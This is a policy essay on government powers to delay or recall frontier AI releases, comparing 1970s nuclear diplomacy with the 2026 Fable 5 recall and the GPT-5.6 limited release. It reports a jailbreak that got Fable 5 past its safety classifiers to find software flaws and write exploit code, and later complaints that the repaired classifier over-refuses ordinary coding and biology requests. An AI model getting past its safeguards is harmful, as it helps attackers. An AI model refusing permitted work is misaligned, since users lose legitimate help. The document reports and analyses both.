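The order of 2 June gives the US government no power to stop a model's release. It required several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may choose those partners together with the government. The order sets no minimum gap between this early access for partners and sale to the public. It also doesn't specify what should happen if officials find a serious flaw late in the 30 days. Under a further clause, this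 part of the order can't be read as authorising a compulsory licence or permit.

Even this was a compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that in May the administration rejected a draft that allowed up to 90 days, and that some in the industry had wanted 14. EY notes that several developers had already agreed in early May to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to their models before release.

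A voluntary arrangement can still have force if companies fear what will follow a refusal. Axios describes the administration's approach in the summer of 2026 as a mixture of export-control threats, licensing requirements and talks with agencies that sometimes disagreed. OpenAI and Anthropic both got what Axios calls "nods" before their wide releases, although the White House insisted that they needed no permission. The order doesn't mention export controls, but a company deciding whether to volunteer its model knew what had just happened to Anthropic. The White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September is also voluntary.

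Two states have binding laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Both require developers to disclose what their models can do, but Just Security points out that neither lets a regulator halt a release or demand a particular repair. California's law concerns catastrophes on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and even a danger of that size entitles the state only to information.

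A regulator has one indirect way to enforce a delay. SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company has promised in its framework to hold back a dangerous model, the attorney general can sue it for releasing one. This makes existing promises more binding, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

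The European Commission has the power to block general-purpose AI models. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on the makers of these models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and ask the company to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. These are "requests" under the Act, but Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company that disregards one up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

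A company doesn't need the Commission's permission before it releases a model in Europe, so the Commission is likely to use this power more often to interrupt sales than to postpone them. The Act also lets the Commission open a "structured dialogue" with the company first. If the company offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A seller could offer a delay that lasts until an agreed condition is met. The weak point is the standard for reducing risk. Just Security complained that neither the Act nor its guidance specifies how far a company must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction. A company that disputes a recall will surely raise this.

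### Did European rules delay AI models?

Since the Commission's new powers have so little history, the best evidence on market access concerns older laws. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. It lists which models reached the EU and UK later than the US, or never did, and gives the most likely reason based on public sources. It found that companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, about 26 percent and 15 percent.

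Europeans seldom had to wait for the best model available at the time. GovAI ranked models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, and found that the UK never waited for the top model. The EU waited 71 days for the web app of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, but developers there got the API on the same day as Americans. A company in Paris could therefore have built its own chat app on the same model. API access like this would leave a large gap in any attempt to keep a dangerous model from European users.

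GovAI counted 68 delays and non-releases, about the sum of 11 percent and 7 percent of 375, so a model that came late to both markets seems to count twice. The researchers attributed 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or limited support for European languages. They call the attribution tentative, and the report hasn't been peer reviewed. Public sources on a delay tend to include the company's own explanation, and a company whose product isn't ready may prefer to blame a regulator.

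The difference between the two markets gives the regulatory explanation some support. The EU and UK have similar data protection laws, but EU authorities enforced theirs more aggressively and took longer to clarify how the rules applied to language models, and the EU had more delays. The EU also has many more languages, which could explain some of the difference. I think regulation probably caused most of the delays, but the study can't show how many of these models would have arrived on time without it.

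The rules that delayed releases mostly concerned training on personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release, but its data end before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Delays became rarer over time, perhaps because regulators had clarified the rules, or because the companies had matured and wanted the sales. In the first five months of 2026, no public release was delayed in either market.

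GovAI studied when models became available but didn't measure how the delays affected people, so its study can't show that the delays improved safety. There is little reason to expect a large improvement, because a model delayed by privacy law may be harmless in every other way. Americans were also using these models throughout the delays, and could have used them to attack European targets such as hospitals.

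### South Korea, 1975 to 1976

Private negotiations over AI releases have left few public records, but governments have declassified a good deal of their nuclear diplomacy. In the 1970s France arranged to sell plants for reprocessing spent reactor fuel to South Korea and Pakistan. Reprocessing separates out the plutonium, which can be used in new fuel or in a bomb. The United States wanted to stop both sales, though it was neither buyer nor seller.

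Washington wanted to deny buyers the technology, which is a much larger request than the delay OpenAI accepted. France had no flaw to repair, since the plant was meant to separate plutonium, and American officials mostly treated postponement as second best. These cases are therefore better evidence about leverage than about how buyers respond to a wait of a few weeks.

Richard Sneider, the American ambassador in Seoul, led the effort to talk South Korea out of its plant, according to the National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea Going Nuclear, Part II* (2017). He had leverage because South Korea wanted a second American power reactor, Kori-2, and had asked the US Export-Import Bank for a $132 million loan and $117 million in credit guarantees, as another National Security Archive document shows.

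Canada was selling South Korea a reactor too, and had already used the sale as leverage. Jang (2017), in *The Effect of ROK-Canada Reactor Deals on Korea's Ratification of the NPT*, argues that Canadian pressure did most to make South Korea ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which it renounced nuclear weapons. The Korean government had agreed to ratify it by early March 1975, before the United States applied any serious pressure.

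On 30 June Washington sent Sneider his talking points in *US Department of State Cable, ROK Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing Plans* (1975). He was to explain that reprocessing was expensive and risky, that even General Electric had failed to do it on a large scale, and that South Korea might one day share a regional plant with its neighbours. He was also to warn that Congress might reject the reactor loan unless Seoul dropped its own plant. The warning was believable partly because Sneider didn't control the decision. Congressional committees had postponed their hearings on condition that the bank notify them, 25 days before signing, that the administration was satisfied with the arrangements for the spent fuel.

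Lodal and Elliott reported in *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, a White House memo from that July, that France would accept cancellation of the sale if its company Saint-Gobain got back the $4 million it had spent. This was a small sum beside $249 million in reactor finance, but they could find no reasonable way to pay it. Congress would regard a direct payment as "buying them off", and repaying the Koreans through aid programmes looked no better. The remaining options were to make Seoul absorb the cost or to ignore the French demand. In an earlier version of the memo, Lodal and Elliott predicted that South Korea would probably put off reprocessing to protect its reactors, but would still have its reasons for wanting a bomb.

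South Korea refused on 23 October. Its acting foreign minister told Sneider that cancelling was impossible at that stage, offered to let Americans inspect the plant, and asked why Washington hadn't objected when Japan acquired the same technology. In *Korean Reprocessing*, a State Department memo of 18 November, Habib and Lord (1975) advised Secretary of State Henry Kissinger to persist. They thought that the Koreans were partly bluffing, and that the Koreans believed Washington was too.

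They proposed a more specific threat that if South Korea went ahead, Washington would withdraw its request to Congress for the $249 million, and future nuclear cooperation could suffer. They wanted Canada to make a parallel approach. They ruled out breaking existing fuel contracts or threatening the military alliance, but American diplomats were to keep saying that cancellation was very important to the overall relationship.

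If Seoul still refused, Habib and Lord would settle for a five-year moratorium, so that President Park Chung-hee could back down without losing face. The State Department's science bureau pointed out that South Korea would expect to proceed freely when the moratorium ended. The bureau was more willing to let South Korea have the plant under close American involvement. It also doubted how hard Washington could fairly press a treaty member over a small plant with a plausible peaceful use.

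By January 1976 South Korea was giving way. In *US Department of State Cable, ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1976), Sneider reported that Deputy Prime Minister Nam had told him on 14 January that Seoul had moved a long way towards reversing its decision. Nam wanted more time and assurances of American help. He added that another minister now recognised how expensive a national plant would be, which gave the government its own reason to change its mind. Sneider replied that the simplest course was to cancel the French contract as soon as possible. Park ended the talks with France that month to avoid friction in the alliance, according to a CIA report described in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*.

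The Americans also had to avoid looking as though they wanted France's customers for themselves. In one telegram, the State Department assured its diplomats that it wasn't trying to keep French companies out of the Korean reactor market. Kissinger later agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow", according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*. But Park suspended the weapons programme itself only in December 1976, under further American pressure. Most of this evidence comes from American officials, who had more to write about their own pressure than about anyone else's. Jang's work on the treaty gives reason for caution, because historians had credited Washington with that success too.

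### Pakistan, 1976 to 1978

Pakistan lost a war to India in 1971, and India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974. By then, Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, had secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons and begun negotiating for a French reprocessing plant, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010).

In its first request, in February 1976, the United States seemed to ask Pakistan for a delay. The State Department's *Approach to Pakistan Concerning Sensitive Nuclear Facilities* (1976) records that an American official asked for "postponement or cancellation" until Pakistan's nuclear programme had developed far enough to show a clear need. Pakistan had one power reactor, which didn't use reprocessed fuel. Its ambassador, Yaqub Khan, answered that the country lacked fossil fuels and might need as many as eight reactors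 within a decade. Building the reprocessing plant would take at least four years, so by his account, if Pakistan waited for a clear need before starting, the plant would be finished late.

In March 1976, France's foreign minister told Kissinger in a letter that France saw "no reasons not to sign", according to the summary in the State Department's *France, 1973–1976*. At the end of the month, Bhutto wrote to President Gerald Ford and defended the plant as peaceful and fully safeguarded, according to the summary in NonProArchive's *Letter from Bhutto to Ford, 30 March 1976* (2023).

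After Bhutto turned Ford down, Kissinger tried to give both Pakistan and France a reason to delay the reprocessing plant. *Kissinger's Interim Decisions Regarding Pakistan's Nuclear Acquisition* (Elliott and Oakley, 1976) describes his plan. France would sell Pakistan power reactors at once, postpone the reprocessing plant for 15 to 25 years, and then own a share of it. Reactors cost much more than a reprocessing plant, so France might even gain financially. The United States would supply some components and cheap finance, and Pakistan would also get A-7 attack aircraft.

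Elliott and Oakley thought this worth trying but doubted it was enough. France could already sell Pakistan reactors, so that part of the offer gave neither side much that was new, and Pakistan wanted to match India soon. The threat was even weaker, because Kissinger was holding back only the A-7s and had ordered his officials to speed up other arms deliveries.

Kissinger took the offer to Pakistan in August. *Diplomacy by toast*, a blog post that quotes a history of the period, describes an offer of 110 aircraft, with advice that Congress would most likely approve it. Bhutto kept the contract. According to a State Department record of a September meeting, Kissinger complained to Yaqub Khan that the French had said they would give way but Bhutto wouldn't, while Bhutto had told him the reverse. Each could avoid giving way by blaming the other.

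Elections in the United States and Pakistan made agreement harder. Kissinger made his offer during an American campaign in which Jimmy Carter was attacking Kissinger's mild response to India's test, according to *Diplomacy by toast* (2017). Early in 1977, British officials heard that France was now willing to cancel but that Pakistan was unlikely to agree before its own election on 7 March, according to NonProArchive's *Pages 56-59 from FCO 66927* (2023).

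Carter's officials drew up a larger package that April, with F-5E fighters, economic aid, a guaranteed supply of reactor fuel and finance for a French reactor. Carter was sceptical of much of it. In July the army overthrew Bhutto, and General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq took power. Washington cut off development aid in September without formally announcing it.

Early in 1978 France, the seller, proposed altering the plant so that it would produce a mixture of uranium and plutonium that Pakistan couldn't use in a weapon. A buyer that wanted only reactor fuel might have accepted the change. Zia rejected it, and the French concluded that he wanted a bomb and backed out of the sale. Pakistan announced the cancellation on 23 August.

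The redesign failed to persuade the buyer but helped the seller decide. An offer to remove only the dangerous part of a product can show, though imperfectly, what a buyer wants it for. Pakistan's foreign minister insisted that his country had an "unfettered right" to do as it wished, and a government with peaceful plans might also refuse conditions it found humiliating.

Meanwhile Pakistan had found a substitute in gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium and offer another route to a bomb. It was secretly buying parts for them, using designs that the metallurgist A. Q. Khan had stolen in the Netherlands. American intelligence had concentrated on plutonium and noticed the centrifuge program late. In October 1978 Washington said it was ready to resume aid, but it cut aid off again the following April because of the centrifuges. France also learned that Pakistan was secretly seeking the technology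 to finish the cancelled plant, according to documents published by the Wilson Center.

### What each buyer needed from Washington

South Korea needed American reactors, fuel and loans, and it needed American protection even more. *Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers* quotes Park as saying in June 1975 that his country would have to develop nuclear weapons if it lost the American nuclear umbrella. He saw a bomb as insurance against losing the alliance, so building one made little sense if it would end the alliance, and Washington never had to make that threat openly.

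Pakistan had no comparable guarantee against India. Zia was still asking for one in 1980, when he dismissed an American offer of $400 million in assistance as "peanuts". Aircraft would have strengthened Pakistan in a conventional war, but they wouldn't have countered an Indian nuclear weapon. State Department officials had concluded in November 1978 that more aid would never give them "decisive leverage" over Pakistan's nuclear programme.

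The two buyers also faced different amounts of pressure, so their needs may not explain the whole difference. Kissinger's officials proposed putting $249 million of South Korea's reactor financing at risk, while Kissinger only withheld A-7 aircraft that Pakistan didn't yet have. Congress made the threat to South Korea more believable and the offer to Pakistan less believable. American diplomats could honestly tell Seoul that Congress would probably refuse the loan, but in Islamabad Kissinger could promise only to ask Congress for the aircraft.

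Canada could influence South Korea because it was still selling the country a reactor. But by early 1977 it had already cut off nuclear exports and technical aid to Pakistan, so it had no nuclear supplies left to withhold.

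## What happened when the US government held back two AI models in 2026?

In June 2026, the US government got two American companies to hold back their best AI models within two weeks of each other. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 under an order, and OpenAI agreed to a request to limit the release of GPT-5.6. By comparison, the government needed months to persuade South Korea to give up its reprocessing plant.

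| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Status beforehand | Released three days earlier | Not yet released |
| Government's action | Asked Anthropic to withdraw them, then imposed export controls | Asked OpenAI to limit the release |
| Reported concern | A jailbreak | Abilities close to those of Mythos |
| Start of the delay | 12 June | 26 June |
| Limited access | Mythos 5, for selected US organizations, from 26 June | About 20 approved partners, from the first day |
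| General availability | Fable 5 on 1 July | 9 July |
| Wait for ordinary customers | 19 days | 13 days |

### The request Anthropic refused

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access program for cyber defence. Anthropic had told the government about the release date several times and nobody had objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

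That week, researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon resells Anthropic's models through its cloud service and has invested at least $13 billion in the company. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was worried about attacks on the financial system. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak, but added that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

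At least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios. Amazon had invested in the company it reported, and it isn't clear that Jassy expected the government to react as it did. Resellers like Amazon are well placed to find flaws because they have access to the model and engineers to test it. They are also an easy source of evidence for a government with only a small testing center of its own.

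Accounts of the Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., mentioned a "national security threat" without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Herrera and Nolan describe the demand as a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models. Nobody could have built and tested a fix in 90 minutes, so in practice the government was asking for a recall. Anthropic disputed the danger and kept both models running.

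The order arrived soon after 5 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get government approval before letting any foreign national use either model, and warned of criminal and civil penalties. American export law also treats giving a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered a Canadian working in California, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had ended everyone's access to both models.

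An export control was poorly suited to this purpose. If Anthropic had been able to verify its customers' nationality, Americans would have kept access to Fable 5, and an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground", because it relied on powers that Congress never designed for AI systems open to the public. But Anthropic complied within hours, long before any court could have considered whether the order was legal.

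A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" and told Axios that "this would have never happened" if the company had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. The source was anonymous, and the claim is easy to make in hindsight. If it's true, though, Anthropic gave up the chance of a shorter pause on its own terms.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after a quarrel about military uses of its models. Later in the spring officials approved Anthropic's list of 111 organizations that were to receive Mythos, and Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a firm of that kind when the government asked, according to a source close to the company,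 but the episode had damaged trust. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was on sale. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also includes worries about unauthorized Chinese access among the government's reported motives. Some officials may therefore have wanted the controls regardless of the jailbreak, and the Amazon report gave them an opportunity to impose them.

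### How serious was the jailbreak?

The government never published its case. Sources told Axios that Amazon's report showed how to reach parts of Mythos that threatened national security. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, wrote that the issue was "serious" but "should be easily resolved".

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far less capable than Fable 5.

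If these results are right, the recall did very little to protect outsiders. Criminals could get this kind of help from a model still on sale, so the danger remained when buyers switched to a substitute.

But officials could accept all of these results and still want Fable 5 withdrawn. Bypassing a weak model's safeguards gives someone only limited help. Fable 5, however, uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. The important question is whether the method, or a variation on it, could have unlocked those abilities. An official told Axios that the administration didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

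Anthropic answers that the method exposed nothing that only Mythos could do. It had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that only requests that looked clearly safe would get through. It calls these blocked but probably harmless requests a safety margin. According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers only got the model to answer requests within this margin, which involved routine defensive work.

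Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs Luta Security, agreed. After reading Amazon's report, she told Axios that the researchers had asked for the kind of help that defenders normally want. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report. Axios mentions no stake she has in Fable 5, but Anthropic showed her the report.

The comparison with weaker models rests on Anthropic's word, and the nearest thing to an official finding also comes through Anthropic. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the original safeguards and the repaired ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is surprising praise for the original set, which another part of the same department had treated as a reason for a recall. The two views don't quite contradict each other, since strong safeguards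 can still have a flaw. But even if Anthropic has reported CAISI's view accurately, CAISI hasn't confirmed that the jailbreak was harmless or that weaker models could do the same.

### The repair and its price

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Two days later the talks had ended with the controls still in place. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which would have turned the recall into a moratorium.

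The government settled for less than it had wanted. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 26 June, citing "significant progress" in the talks and letting the company restore Mythos 5 to some users. These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. That makes sense if the government was mainly worried about who was using the model, because it knew who these users were. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

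The repair was a new classifier, trained to recognize and block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. By Anthropic's own account, it blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. That figure covers only one known technique, so buyers can't use it to judge how well the model would resist a new one.

When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same software flaws. If the danger was the specific help the Amazon researchers got, passing the request to Opus 4.8 does little to reduce it. The arrangement makes more sense as a way to stop people from using the technique as a first step towards Mythos-level help.

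Because of the repair, Fable 5 refuses more of its buyers' harmless requests. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags such requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though it didn't say how much more often, and promised to refine it. Within days, some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse, restricting more coding tasks and blocking basic biology questions. The new classifier could explain the coding complaints, but the biology complaints may have had another cause, because *Fable’s Return and Fallout* notes that Fable 5 had blocked some biological research questions from the day of its release.

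Anthropic also made four promises to the government:

- It would give government testers expanded early access to any model that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the model's safeguards, and would assign its own engineers to help them.
- It would tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the new safeguards it built in response, and hand over its reports on attackers before publishing them.
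- It would set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and contribute computing power.
- It would work with the government and other sellers towards a voluntary security and testing standard for frontier models.

Separately, it began drafting a common scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

The four promises give the government an earlier look at the next model and more say over what happens to it, but none of them repairs the flaw that Amazon found. Lutnick's explanation, according to Bove, was that the government had spent the two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. It is hard to tell from this whether the classifier or the promises ended the recall, which a seller facing the next recall would want to know.

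### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

OpenAI began showing GPT-5.6 to the administration before Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, according to Axios. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, then asked OpenAI to limit the release. They don't seem to have had a particular flaw in mind. A source said the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and it wanted to check that the safeguards were adequate. On Wednesday 24 June, Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

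OpenAI's own rules wouldn't have required this caution. The company reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful of the three versions, fell below the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. In tests on two web browsers, the model found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it didn't put together a complete attack by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests can't cover every way of using a model.

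In a memo to staff on 25 June, quoted by The Information, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". He hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later", which gave customers who believed him a date to plan around. The release came 13 days after the preview began. Fable 5's customers had no such date. On 18 June an Anthropic manager in Seoul said he was very confident that the model would return "in the coming days", but it took another 13 days to return.

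The approvals were informal. According to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI sent the government a list of names and received feedback, and its executives said they couldn't share details of how the White House decided. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* points out that OpenAI didn't name the partners or say what kinds of organization they were. A company that was left out couldn't learn whether the government had rejected it or OpenAI had never proposed it.

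During the delay, CAISI carried out further tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions, and outside specialists kept trying to break the safeguards. OpenAI also wanted to learn from the partners whether people could get legitimate work done, and said it would use their feedback to reduce unnecessary blocks before the wider release. Later customers may therefore have received a slightly better product, although OpenAI is the only source for the feedback plan.

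On 7 July a source told Axios that the government had approved the release. A White House official denied that OpenAI had needed or received permission, and said that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies" (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*).

This is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo. Both accounts can be accurate, in a narrow sense, only if officials gave opinions about customers and OpenAI chose to treat them as decisions. OpenAI had good reason to do so. After the Fable 5 order, a person familiar with the matter told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House" and called the arrangement a licensing regime in all but name.

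### What buyers did

Most of the recorded reactions concern Fable 5. Its business customers had to do some unplanned work, even when they had a substitute ready. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to find and reroute every tool that could call either model, including any that adopted Anthropic's newest model automatically. It also advised them to record when access had stopped, find out which foreign employees had been using the models, and check that their contracts and internal rules allowed them to move work to another model before doing so.

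The recall would have caused more disruption if it had come later. Fable 5 had been on sale for about three days, and the research firm Forrester judged that businesses hadn't yet built it deeply into their systems, according to the blog post *Quantitative Analysis* (2026). A recall after a year of use would have faced the problem Collingridge described, that a technology is hard to control once it is widely used.

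Resellers lost Fable 5 along with everyone else. Anthropic restored it on its own services first, and customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft got it back soon afterwards. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that some employees joked that the company had "snitched", while others were sorry they never got to use Fable 5. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* cites a Bloomberg report that the 20 partners in the GPT-5.6 preview got the model through Amazon's cloud service.

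European and Canadian leaders were alarmed that an American rule could cut off their countries' projects without warning, according to Martindale's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (2026). Business Standard's *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* quoted Neehar Pathare, who runs an Indian cybersecurity company, as saying that Indian banks and financial firms had been designing security tests around the new models, and that without the models, repairing a flaw would again take weeks instead of hours. This may overstate the immediate loss, because Pathare sells security services and the banks were still designing the tests. But his complaint is an example of a delay exposing outsiders to harm.

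Fortune (2026) suggested that foreign customers might gradually switch to models made in their own countries, although Europe had none that could match the American ones. The GPT-5.6 preview seemed less disruptive for foreign customers, because OpenAI planned to add some international partners in the second week and nobody abroad lost a product they were already using.

Compensation was small and came from Anthropic. Tech Jacks Solutions, citing Forbes, said subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June could get a partial refund if they cancelled by 20 June, but advised readers to check this with Anthropic. Tech Jacks Solutions also warned business customers that standard service agreements don't usually cover a suspension ordered by a government. A firm that had spent a week rerouting its software would probably have had to absorb the cost.

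When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic included it in paid plans only until 7 July, for up to half of a subscriber's weekly limit. After that, subscribers would have to buy credits to use it. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back* reported that this gave them fewer free days than Anthropic had originally offered. After a backlash, Anthropic moved the date to 12 July, according to Android Authority's *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff* (2026), and then to 19 July. The developer Simon Willison attributed the second extension to the arrival of GPT-5.6 Sol, which he considered clearly a model of the same class, but the Anthropic announcement quoted in Willison (2026) does not give that reason.

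### Did buyers switch?

*Quantitative Analysis* has the only direct measurements of switching during the recall. Its figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models from many sellers, and measure traffic in tokens, the small pieces of text sellers use to measure use. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7 percent in the week when Fable 5 came out to 17.6 percent in the last full week of June. Over the same period, the share of the GLM models, made by the Chinese company Z.AI, rose from zero to 6.7 percent. The post concludes that GLM took share from Anthropic.

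I doubt the recall explains most of this. Z.AI announced GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the order, at a tenth of Fable 5's price, and a cheap and capable new model would have attracted customers anyway. DeepSeek and Google, which had lost no models, also lost share. The starting figure of zero also looks wrong, because the post's daily table shows an older GLM model handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, which would be nearly 2 percent of that week's traffic.

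The choice of starting week matters too. Fable 5's launch had raised Anthropic's share, so some fall was likely once the model was gone. In the week before the launch, Anthropic had 19.1 percent of roughly 24 trillion tokens, or about 4.6 trillion. In the last week of June, it had 17.6 percent of 32 trillion, or 5.6 trillion. So Anthropic was handling about a fifth more traffic after losing Fable 5 than before launching it. Many customers probably went back to its older models. The post also quotes an observer who described the move to GLM as "partial routing, not overnight replacement", which fits the numbers better than the post's headline does.

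American businesses didn't abandon Anthropic after the recall. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, which uses spending data from the payment-card company's customers, found that 43.5 percent of US businesses paid Anthropic in July, up 1.1 percentage points from June. Fable 5 sold more slowly than Ramp had expected. Two months after its release, it accounted for 11 percent of companies' spending on Anthropic, according to Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026). The recall may have put some buyers off, but the price may have too. Fable 5 costs $10 per million tokens sent to it and $50 per million it writes, compared with $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Ramp's figures cover only American businesses, so they don't show whether Anthropic lost foreign customers, who had the most reason to leave.

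OpenAI seems to have lost little by waiting. A report quoted by Willison said the company's annualized revenue had risen 35 percent so far that quarter, to more than $40 billion, and attributed the rise to the launch of GPT-5.6. No one has published figures on what OpenAI's customers did during the 13 days. Most presumably kept using GPT-5.5.

### An order against a request

The order was much faster. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 about nine hours after the 1 p.m. call, and a seller that disputes the danger will seldom act that fast voluntarily. The government didn't need to hurry with GPT-5.6, because it had seen the model before customers had. The order also took longer to end, perhaps because the two sides had to agree on a repair and many other things while they were barely talking to each other.

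It probably cost more as well. The seller faced a possible long ban shortly before a stock-market listing. FutureSearch, a forecaster, estimated that lifting the controls raised its pessimistic figure for Anthropic's value in 90 days from about $627 billion to $720 billion, while its middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These are one forecaster's figures, but the pattern is plausible, because investors had more reason to fear that the government might switch off a model again than to fear 19 days of lost sales.

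Neither company got clear reasons. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter it received gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic worked out which flaw was at issue, so it had something to repair. OpenAI had nothing specific to repair and could only help the testers finish. Both companies objected to the process, but neither disputed that the government might sometimes make it wait. Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases under a process set out in law, and that the directive didn't follow such a process. OpenAI asked for a "repeatable process" for future models.

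The order also drew more resentment than the request, though not always towards the government. *Quantitative Analysis* tracked comments on Hacker News and Reddit and found that anger at the government peaked on 12 June and then faded. Distrust of Anthropic grew over the same weeks and was stronger by 2 July, when customers had seen the new restrictions and the coming charges. Comments on two websites are weak evidence about buyers in general, but buyers may well blame a seller for a delay that a government imposed, particularly if the product comes back worse or more expensive.

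These two delays don't show that requests work better than orders, because the order to Anthropic may be the reason that the request to OpenAI succeeded. OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic after it refused. The government had also asked Anthropic to take back a product that people were already using, which is a bigger request than a limited launch. And Anthropic had been fighting with the Pentagon since February, while OpenAI had been showing officials its model for weeks. To learn what a request can do alone, one would need to see how a seller responds without a recent example of what follows a refusal.

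The cases provide even less evidence about safety. Nobody can count the attacks that the delays prevented between 12 June and 9 July, and the government hasn't shown that they prevented any. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 remained available throughout.

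## Does giving some buyers early access make a delay easier and more useful?

A delay protects outsiders only if somebody uses the time well. In June 2026 Anthropic used the time to build a classifier, and government testers used it to examine GPT-5.6. Early access can let buyers use the time too, because a bank or software company that gets a new model first can use it to repair its own systems before attackers get the model. Security researchers have long had a similar arrangement for single software flaws.

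### Coordinated disclosure

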